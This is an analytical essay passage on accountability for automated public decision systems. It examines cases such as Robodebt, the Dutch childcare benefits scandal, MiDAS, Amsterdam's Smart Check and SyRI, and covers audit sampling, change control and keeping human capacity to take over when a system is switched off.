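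From 2017, members of the appeals tribunal ruled in individual cases that an average did not prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish these rulings, and the department did not appeal against them but kept using averages to claim debts from other people. In November 2019, facing a test case in the Federal Court, the government conceded that a debt based on averaging had no proper legal basis. By then it had wrongly taken A$721 million from around 400,000 people, according to SBS News. Some of them went without food, and some died by suicide.

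The government agreed to repay the money and to pay another A$112 million to settle a first class action. The lawyers reopened the matter after a royal commission uncovered facts that the settlement had not taken into account. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reported that a Federal Court judge approved a further A$548.5 million in June 2026, including A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people. That is an average of A$3,800 each. In total, the scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion.

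The payments are due before the end of 2026 and will be exempt from tax and from the income tests for benefits, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026) records that Parliament passed the necessary bill in September. The company that financed the class action has gone to the appeals court over its share, according to Caulfield's *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (2026).

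Individual officials took even longer to answer for the scheme. The royal commission reported in July 2023 and condemned the scheme's "venality, incompetence and cowardice", quoted in SBS News' *Robodebt Royal Commission report released, recommending civil and criminal prosecutions*. It referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which declined to investigate them. *Inspector's Report into the National Anti-Corruption Commission's decision not to investigate referrals* (2024) criticised what the NACC's commissioner did after declaring a conflict of interest over one of the six.

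After a fresh investigation, the NACC found on 11 March 2026, more than six years after the scheme ended, that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It cleared the other four. Andrew Wilkie (2026), an independent member of parliament, called the finding a rare moment of accountability, but thought many people would struggle to reconcile the lack of criminal referrals with the harm.

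Matthias's theory explains almost nothing about Robodebt, because the rule was predictable, anybody with a calculator could check it, and some officials had been told that it was unlawful. The damage came from the problem of many hands and the contestation gap, and an official made both worse by hiding the legal issue.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an advance towards childcare costs. From 2013 it used a risk model to score applications, and officials checked those with the highest scores. The model learned from past cases, but it produced only a score and was much simpler than a current language model. One of the risk model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

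Much of the harm came after the score was assigned. The authority read the law as requiring parents to repay the whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros, if they lacked proof of payment for even a small part of their own contribution. Parliament had demanded a hard line on fraud. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court for such cases, accepted this all-or-nothing reading until October 2019, so parents who appealed to human judges also lost.

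People inside and outside the authority had known for some time. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families. That year one of the authority's own lawyers also advised it to compensate parents, but managers did not act on her memo. Meanwhile families fell into debt, some lost their homes, and courts placed some of their children in care.

A parliamentary committee published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. It promised at least €30,000 to each parent recognised as a victim. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021 for its use of nationality data, so one part of the state paid another. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal case, partly because the tax authority is immune from prosecution as an organ of the state. Bovens had noted more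 than a decade earlier that Dutch law exempts organs of the state from criminal liability, although local public bodies can be liable.

The cabinet's resignation was a dramatic form of political accountability, but it did little for individual parents. Working out what each family lost takes years, and the recovery programme was still assessing claims in 2025. A second parliamentary inquiry, in February 2024, spread the blame across parliament, government and the courts. This was probably fair, but it also illustrates Thompson's worry about collective responsibility, because blame shared so widely puts little pressure on any one person or institution.

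### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, a program that could find claimants guilty of fraud. MiDAS compared claims with employers' records and, if the two did not match, sent the claimant multiple-choice questions. If the claimant did not answer within ten days, it treated the claim as fraudulent. Many of the questions went to online accounts that former claimants had stopped checking. The penalty was up to four times the disputed amount, plus interest, and the state could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

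The agency stopped these automatic findings in 2015 and later reviewed them. The program had decided 40,195 cases alone, and 85 per cent of those findings were wrong. Staff had taken some part in another 22,589 cases, and 44 per cent of those findings were wrong. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the figures do not measure how much the staff helped. But the agency still wrongly accused almost 10,000 people in cases where staff took part.

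The agency repaid about $21 million. Grant Bauserman and other claimants also wanted damages, and sued in 2015. The state argued that they had sued too late, and that nobody could claim money from it for breaching the state constitution's guarantee of a fair procedure. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*, the Michigan Supreme Court rejected the first defence in 2019 and the second in July 2022, by four votes to three. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement that October.

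The claimants therefore spent seven years just establishing that they could seek damages. The 2022 ruling matters beyond MiDAS because it makes the state liable, so a claimant does not have to identify the programmer or manager who chose to treat a failure to respond as fraud.

### A language model at Veterans Affairs

Robodebt and MiDAS followed simple rules. A 2025 case involved a general-purpose language model, though it concerned contracts instead of individual claims. The Trump administration's cost-cutting team, DOGE, wanted to find contracts that the US Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. A DOGE engineer with no background in health care wrote a program that used an OpenAI model to mark contracts as "munchable", meaning the department could do without them.

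ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, obtained the code and published its findings in June 2025. The program gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, although the details of the work often came later. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth only thousands. It marked more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable", and ProPublica found that the department had cancelled at least two dozen of those. The engineer said he would never recommend running his code and simply following its output. The department said its staff had reviewed the contracts before any cancellation.

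Both statements may be true, but together they make it very hard to hold anyone responsible. The engineer could point to the reviewers, the reviewers could point to the list, and the supplier had only provided a general tool. The engineer's choices about how much text the model saw and what "munchable" meant mattered more than the model's unpredictability, and anyone who compared a few outputs with the contracts could have found the wrong values. A veteran who later noticed that a service had disappeared would have had no letter to appeal against.

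### What each remedy can do

These cases suggest that an authority needs several remedies at once.

| Remedy | Nobody foresaw the error | Many hands | Moral crumple zone | Contestation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named responsible official | No | Yes | Can make it worse | Partly |
| Reasons for each decision | No | No | No | Yes, if accurate |
| Decision logs | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Article 86 of the EU AI Act | No | Partly | No | Partly |
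| Appeal to a person | No | No | No | Yes |
| State liability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Supplier contracts | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |

State liability is the best answer to an error nobody could have foreseen, provided the claimant does not have to prove fault. A legislature would have to write such a rule, because ordinary law on damages often requires fault or protects the state. State liability is a weak deterrent, because taxpayers fund the compensation and the officials who chose the system may have moved on by the time it is paid. Charging the compensation to the agency's own budget would get managers' attention, but it might also leave less money for other claimants.

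When many people contribute to a decision, the forum holding them to account first needs someone to question. Naming a responsible official meets that need, as Albania's cabinet did when it decreed that the prime minister was responsible for the AI system Diella. To show what happened, the agency also needs to keep a log of the system's version, the data it used, its recommendation, the documents the official opened and what she changed. The forum can then judge people on their own contributions, and the agency can search for others affected by the same error.

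The supplier holds part of this evidence, so the contract should require it to keep records, explain faults and give auditors access. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, says courts can handle trade secrets by letting a challenger's experts see the documents in confidence. He thinks a system too secret for anyone to evaluate should not decide people's rights. The contract can also make the supplier reimburse the agency for certain errors, but a claimant should never have to seek her rent money from the supplier.

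A named official can easily become a "moral crumple zone", someone blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent. Schmitz and Bryson offer a good test for who should answer for a decision, which is whether the person has both room to decide and something to lose. The manager who set the workload and could have stopped the system meets this test, but a caseworker who cannot change her workload does not. The log protects the caseworker here because it can provide evidence that the summary on her screen left out the vital document.

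The reasons for a decision matter most to the person it affects. Many Robodebt recipients could have spotted the mistake at once if their letters had included the sentence "we divided your annual income by 26". A language model could write such explanations cheaply for every case, though the reasons it gives may not be the actual reasons for the decision. Caputo would require each explanation to cite evidence in the file, and would have those citations checked and the stated factors tested against the system's behaviour in similar cases.

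Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. If she asks, the organisation, rather than the system's supplier, must give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

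The right does not oblige anyone to reconsider the decision. It covers only listed systems, and applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. A scheme as simple as Robodebt might not count as AI. The Act's duties for high-risk benefits systems start only in December 2027, so the right will probably be of little use to claimants before then.

The GDPR may help sooner where a decision is solely automated. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's highest court held that a person can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

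When an explanation shows that a decision is wrong, an appeal to a person can correct it. But in Robodebt, the tribunal repeatedly found the flaw and the department settled only with the few people who had appealed. A legislature could require the agency to publish every ruling that rejects a method and, within a fixed time, either appeal against the ruling or apply it to all similar cases. This requirement would not have helped Dutch parents before 2019, because their judges shared the authority's reading of the law.

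### Responsibility without moral machines

Schmitz and Bryson argue that an authority should use AI only where lines of human accountability are clear, staff can verify the work, and the use harms neither the faithful execution of the law nor the long-term stability that a civil service provides. They want to avoid what they call "ethics sinks", where responsibility disappears because people mistake a machine for a moral agent.

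Schmitz and Bryson consider attributing responsibility to the AI systems themselves, but reject it. A developer can build a system that responds to penalties, as officials do, but can just as easily remove that response or delete the system's memory of the penalty. Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders suggested in 2004 that people could censure artificial agents by modifying, disconnecting or deleting them. Schmitz and Bryson compare this to swatting flies, which removes a nuisance without holding the fly responsible. They also reject using public perception to decide whether an AI system can be responsible, since a company could then buy moral status for its product through advertising.

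A person would still have to explain to parliament why an AI system was running, even if the legislature required each system to have an insurance fund from which victims could claim. A supporter of machine responsibility might propose such a fund, and it might work as compensation, but the state can already provide that. The proposal would also let a careless minister blame the system.

The rule that staff must be able to verify the system's work is harder to satisfy than Schmitz and Bryson suggest. They argue that people can always check a system by its inputs and outputs, even if they cannot follow its inner workings, as long as laws and decisions remain readable to humans. Their example is a system that lists where two documents disagree, which a person can confirm by reading both. Noticing a document that the system never mentioned is much harder, and in tests, reviewers often could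 not tell good advice from bad.

Robodebt is a harder case for the framework. The line of accountability for ministers and department heads was clear, and officials could easily check the arithmetic. The scheme survived because some of those who knew about the problem kept quiet or ignored it. Good design makes it possible to hold people to account, as Schmitz and Bryson acknowledge, but a forum still has to do so. Their third rule might have stopped the scheme, but they provide no measure of when a system harms a civil service's stability.

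### The scrutable state

Caputo argues that governments need expertise to deal with complex technology, but that courts and the public then struggle to follow what the experts do. American law has responded with more and more procedure. A recent revision of one air-quality standard took three years to change a single number and drew 700,000 comments. He wants government to become "scrutable", so that outsiders can understand why an agency acted and who was responsible.

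In June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the US Supreme Court ended the rule that had let Congress protect the leaders of expert agencies from removal by the president. Caputo reads the decision as an attempt to make responsibility easier to trace, since the president is now more clearly answerable for what an agency does. But he objects that the Court's approach sacrifices expertise just when new technologies make it more necessary.

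His own proposal would extend the administrative record, the file a court examines when it reviews an agency's action. The agency would keep a "Model and System Dossier" for each AI system it relies on to make rules or decide cases. The dossier would cover the system's role, data, test results and changes, the officials in charge, and any limits the supplier places on disclosure. If an update materially changed outcomes or the reasons behind them, the agency would have to give public notice and an explanation.

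Courts would then practise "deference to audit". If an agency had kept the dossier, monitored the system and obtained independent verification, a court would presume that the technical side of its decision was reasonable. A challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias that the tests had missed. The court could then choose a remedy that suited the case. It might order the agency to correct the flaw instead of cancelling millions of decisions, which might leave many people unsure of their position even though the flaw had not harmed them.

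The presumption suits a dispute about the whole system better than one about a single claimant's case. A system that is right 98 per cent of the time may pass every audit and still be wrong about her. If the system misread her payslip, the dossier will not show it, and she probably cannot afford an expert.

The agency would also write most of the dossier, so it could mislead readers, as Robodebt's officials misled colleagues in another department about a much simpler scheme. Caputo proposes adding outside auditors, such as the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, and the agencies' inspectors general. He accepts that they would need more technical staff and that the proposal could add another layer of paperwork. He writes that it fails if the cost of audits rises in step with the complexity of the systems.

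The two proposals are fairly compatible in practice, since the dossier could supply the evidence that Schmitz and Bryson's human lines of accountability require. The deeper disagreement is about officials. Caputo sees civil servants' private goals, such as promotion or an easy life, as a problem that procedure has never solved. He hopes developers will one day be able to align AI systems reliably with a statute's aims. Schmitz and Bryson would rather keep officials who question a bad instruction.

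Robodebt offers some support to both sides. Ambition and fear kept senior officials quiet, as Caputo would expect. But frontline staff warned their managers that the debts were wrong, while a system perfectly aligned with its instructions would simply have sent the letters. The warnings failed because no forum had to consider them. An agency could log staff objections in the dossier and send them directly to the outside auditor, so that managers could not suppress them. A court could give weight to a good audit when an industry group challenges the whole system, but none when a single claimant says that the agency has her income wrong.

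## Checking the system in service and withdrawing its authority

The housing office's program loses its permission after a year unless the Director renews it. An expiry date puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to keep the program. Without one, a critic would have to prove that something had gone wrong, usually with no access to the files, and the office could keep the program by doing nothing.

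A system that met the conditions for its approval may no longer meet them a year later. The supplier may have replaced the model that produces the recommendations. Parliament may have amended the benefit rules without anyone changing the software, as happened in Australia. If a large local employer closes, the office will receive many claims from people with redundancy pay, which the system may rarely have handled. Officials' behaviour changes too. An official who has found the last forty recommendations correct will be tempted to skim the next, even though the written procedure still requires her to read the file.

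### What the monthly figures can hide

The override rate, or the share of recommendations that officials reject, is about 6 per cent in the Director's office. If it fell to almost zero, the system might have become very good, or officials might have stopped reading the recommendations. Only planted errors can distinguish between the two. A rising rate could mean that the model has got worse, or that officials have learned about a change in the law that the software does not yet reflect.

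Review times are easy to record but can mislead. A fall from 12 minutes to 8 may only mean that officials have got used to the screen. A steady 12-minute average can hide an hour in which someone closed forty files, and officials who know that their manager monitors review times can leave a file open without reading it. Recording which documents they opened is more useful. The length of the review hardly matters if an official refused Marta's claim without opening her letter.

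If claimants win 40 of 50 appeals, the office may be making bad decisions, or only people with very strong cases may be appealing. A fall in appeals could mean better decisions or a refusal letter that claimants don't understand. An office that settles every strong case before the hearing will win most of those that remain. The Director should therefore count settlements along with appeals, and read the files behind both.

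Differences between groups also need careful interpretation. A higher refusal rate for foreign nationals might come from discrimination or from a residence rule that Parliament wrote. Equal refusal rates can also be misleading, since the system might wrongly refuse some people in one group and wrongly pay some in another. In a group of 30 claimants, three decisions change the rate by 10 percentage points, so the office may need several months of data before it can tell a pattern from chance.

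The Director should decide in advance which figures will prompt an investigation and which will stop the system, because once her staff depend on it, they will find plausible excuses for bad months.

### A random check that finds no errors

The 6,000 automatic grants have no override rate or review time, because no official reviews them before payment. Suppose staff re-examine 300 of them, chosen at random, and find no error. This does not show that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance that 300 random grants contain no error is (1 − p)^300. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

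(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

The bound is therefore about 1 per cent, so there could still be up to about 60 wrong grants a month. At €900 each, their first payments would total €54,000. For any sample without errors, the bound is approximately 3 divided by the sample size. If staff had found one error in the 300, the bound would have been about 1.6 per cent, or 95 grants a month.

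The calculation assumes that staff recognise every wrong grant they see. If they spot only 60 per cent, the bound rises to about 1.7 per cent, or 100 grants. Checking a grant against the register the program used will not reveal a mistake in that register, so staff should ask the landlord or employer directly about some of the sampled grants.

To bring the bound down to 0.1 per cent, or six wrong grants a month, the Director would need about 3,000 grants without an error. At 12 minutes each, that is 600 hours, as much as her five officials spend on all the recommendations. She could instead combine ten monthly samples of 300, provided that all of them are free of errors and neither the program nor the mix of claims has changed. (A month has only 6,000 grants, so about 2,400 would be enough to establish the bound for that month alone.)

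Appeals may seem to contradict the sample. Few people appeal against a full grant, but some will, for example because their payments started a month late. Suppose 20 people successfully challenge grants from the month in which staff found no errors in the sample. Both results can be right, because a random sample of 300 would include none of those 20 cases more than a third of the time. If 90 people won, the sample result would be much harder to believe, because a random sample would include none of their cases only about 1 per cent of the time. It would be more likely that staff did not choose the files at random or that they repeated the program's mistake.

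In both situations the Director should act on the appeals and look for what the cases have in common, because each appeal is a known error and the sample only puts an upper limit on how many undiscovered errors are likely. If 18 of the 20 claimants have two surnames, the program may be matching them to the wrong records. If the office makes only 60 automatic grants a month to people with two surnames, the error rate in that group is 30 per cent, even though the overall rate looks tiny. The office should stop automatic grants to this group and search its past decisions for the same problem.

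### Changes that need fresh permission

If a system's authorization is reviewed only at its annual renewal, a change made in the second month could go unexamined for ten months. The White House budget office's 2025 memorandum on federal AI, M-25-21, usefully defines a "significant modification" as an update to the AI, or to the conditions of its use, that meaningfully alters its impact and makes earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. The number of lines of code changed does not affect whether an update qualifies.

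Even if a new model version is better on average, it may make different mistakes, and officials have learned to look for the old ones. Before anyone relies on the new version, the Director can run it on last month's 3,000 closed claims. If 120 recommendations change, officials can decide those claims from the documents and see which version was right more often. At 40 minutes per claim, this would take 80 hours. They should also repeat the planted-error test with mistakes typical of the new version.

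Adding a data source can alter decisions even if the model stays the same. Electricity records, for example, might help show whether a flat is occupied, but they would mislead the system about a tenant who works nights or cannot afford heating. The office would also need legal authority to use them. Students in shared halls would be a new type of case for a program used on ordinary tenants, and its past results with tenants are weak evidence of how it will treat students. Cutting the number of reviewing officials from five to three should also require fresh permission, because the original permission was granted on the assumption that someone would have time to read the files.

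Some changes, such as a repair to a security flaw, cannot wait for a month of tests. The Director could approve these for 30 days and check a larger sample in the meantime. Updates that are insignificant alone can also add up to a different system, so each annual renewal should include a comparison of the current version with the one she last tested fully.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's experience with Smart Check, a welfare model, shows why tests before launch are not enough. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* is based on documents and code from the city, and on tests the city ran for the journalists on data it could not legally share.

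Smart Check selected welfare applications for an investigator, who could ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of cases and show less bias than its caseworkers. It used a model whose workings people can inspect, with 15 inputs that did not include gender or ethnic background. The model learned from past investigations, more than half of which were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of welfare recipients.

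The city first ran the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. It wanted to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly, so it compared the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. By that measure the model treated people without Dutch citizenship worse, but other measures were available.

| Result for the first model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
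|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Applicants wrongly flagged (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The last row shows the reverse gap, with flags on Dutch applicants more likely to be mistaken. When groups differ in how many applications merit investigation, narrowing the gap on one measure tends to widen it on another. An office that monitors group differences therefore has to choose a measure and defend the choice. Amsterdam's choice was sensible for investigations, since an unnecessary home visit does harm even if investigators find nothing.

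The city weighted the training cases differently by nationality, and most of the gap disappeared. It then used the model on all incoming applications for a few months in 2023. According to the Dutch government's algorithm register, an employee was to check each result. In this pilot the bias reappeared in the opposite direction, with Dutch applicants more likely than others to be wrongly flagged. Women were also 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The number of investigations mostly rose, and they were hardly any better at finding problems. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold for flagging could have prevented the extra investigations, but finds the reversed bias harder to explain.

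Amsterdam shelved Smart Check in late November 2023. On openresearch.amsterdam, the city describes the pilot's results as positive on the chosen metrics and attributes the ending to the city council, which shared concerns about bias and the use of personal data that had been raised by the Participatieraad, a body representing the people most affected. The journalists' account of the pilot is better supported because they published the figures, although the city could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results for them. The council's objections may still have been the deciding factor, since how much personal data a city should use is not a question of accuracy.

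The pilot's one avoidable weakness was that the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could not compare the two over the same months. If the city had left a random tenth of the applications to caseworkers, it would have known whether they screened better than the model, and some caseworkers would have stayed in practice.

### The American deadline of April 2026

Amsterdam ended one system after examining it. M-25-21 tried to make every civilian US federal agency do the same. It gave them 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document seven minimum practices for each high-impact use of AI. Agencies must test the system before launch, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight, offer timely human review and appeals where appropriate, and let users and the public comment. A reviewer from outside the development team must examine the impact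 assessment, and a named person must sign to accept the risk. If a use does not comply, the agency must "safely discontinue" it.

Agencies have two lawful ways to run a high-impact system without all seven practices. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice in writing if following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must recertify the waiver every year, and the agency must publish a summary of it. Small, short pilots are also exempt if the chief AI officer has approved them, though agencies should still apply the practices where practicable.

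The memorandum has two larger gaps. By its own terms, it creates no rights for the public, so a claimant probably cannot sue an agency for missing the deadline. It also excludes software that only follows rules written by humans, so it would not have covered Robodebt or the Director's fixed program for simple grants.

FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports on 28 agencies that journalists asked about the deadline. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the required fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, and had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued anything that fell short. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory listed both the monitoring and the independent review as incomplete. Five departments, including Justice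 and Homeland Security, had published no update.

The Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency together reclassified three uses as not high-impact, so the agencies no longer had to apply the required practices to them. The Small Business Administration had identified no high-impact uses, and in September its inspector general called for better classification, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). Waivers were rare, and the one FedScoop described let the Department of Energy skip the independent review of a document search tool that the department did not class as high-impact.

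FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes the update that Homeland Security published in July. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had retired its "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated people from one to five on the risk that they would abscond while their immigration cases were pending. ICE also moved a licence-plate reader back to "pilot", although it had been operating since September 2025, and deleted the entries on its safeguards. The border agency downgraded an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and erased completed safeguard entries. Nobody outside the department can tell whether it met the requirements by April and published late, or kept using systems it should have stopped using.

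The deadline prompted agencies to document safeguards and retire some systems. But most of the evidence comes from the agencies' own reports, and a completed field does not prove that anyone ran a test. About 9 per cent of the uses in the 2025 inventory were retired, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, but an agency may retire a system because it was unlawful, useless or old. The inventory also lists 110 uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not. Relabelling a system is easier than testing it or switching it off, so the power to relabel should belong to someone who does not run the system. The old safeguard records should stay public after the label changes.

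### SyRI before a Dutch court

A court can withdraw a system's authority against the government's wishes. SyRI, a Dutch government system, linked data from bodies such as municipalities, benefit agencies and the tax authority to produce "risk reports" on people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. A model gave points for indicators of risk, and anyone who scored above a fixed threshold became a potential case. Analysts removed false positives before the ministry sent out any report.

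A coalition of civil society groups and two individuals sued the state in March 2018, and the largest trade union federation joined them. The Hague District Court gave its judgment on 5 February 2020 and summarised it in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020). The court agreed that fraud was serious enough to justify measures of this kind, but held that the legislation violated Article 8 of the Convention, which protects private life, because the use of SyRI was not transparent and verifiable enough. It declared that the legislation had no binding effect, which left SyRI without a legal basis.

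The state had not disclosed the model or its indicators, and it did not notify people when it made a report about them. They could learn of a report only by asking, so hardly anyone could defend themselves. The human check did not make up for these problems, because the method of final selection was also secret. The government had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, which the claimants argued was discriminatory. The court found that nobody could assess whether the safeguards against that risk were adequate, but it did not find that SyRI had discriminated.

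This reasoning does not depend on the error rate, so a sample of 3,000 perfect risk reports would not have refuted it. The case also took almost two years, and the claimants had to challenge the legislation as a whole because individuals knew so little about their own cases. If a legislature requires a system's criteria to be published, such a challenge is less necessary, and auditors have something to check long before a court hears the case.

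### Who does the work when the system is off

An office can withdraw a system's authority only if someone can take over its work. Without the system, officials in the housing office would need 1,500 hours a month to handle the 6,000 simple grants, at 15 minutes each. The 3,000 claims they now decide with its recommendations would take 2,000 hours instead of 600. The office would therefore need 2,900 more hours a month, or about 24 more officials. If the Director has used the system to cut 24 posts, she can still order it stopped, but families will wait months for their rent money.

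This dependence can keep a non-compliant system running. Under the Biden administration's earlier rules, agencies could request an extension to meet the safeguards. One factor in granting it was whether taking the AI offline might interrupt critical services, according to *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference*, a page on the US government's CIO.gov site. This is reasonable because people need their benefits, but it rewards agencies for having no alternative to the AI. The current ground for waivers, an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations, creates the same incentive.

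Staff cuts are already affecting supervision. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reports that at a conference in October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore". He would give AI agents minimal privileges, let them do the work and report back, and monitor the networks continuously. A customs official at the same event still favoured keeping humans in the loop. Rojas was speaking about IT and security, and his monitoring might well catch an intruder. But an agency with too few people to check the agents' work probably also has too few to take over that work when the monitoring raises an alarm.

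The Director can prepare less disruptive alternatives to a full shutdown. If a new version causes the fault, she can go back to the last one she approved, provided it still matches the law and the supplier still supports it. If the fault affects only people with two surnames, she can send just those claims to officials. Neither option would help after a ruling like the one on SyRI, which removed the legal basis for every version at once. She would then need people who can decide claims by hand, such as former caseworkers who now work elsewhere in the department and return to do this for two days each quarter.

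Her five officials need practice too. In the monthly comparison of claims with and without recommendations, each of them would decide 20 claims from the documents alone. New staff should do this before they see their first recommendation. At each renewal, the Director should also count how many people could decide a claim unaided the next morning, and reduce the system's share of the work if there are too few.

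She can test the whole arrangement by switching the system off for one ordinary day each quarter. That day's 300 simple grants and 150 recommendations would add about 145 hours of work, which borrowed staff could clear within a week. The office would also find out whether it still has the paper forms and a working password for the old register.
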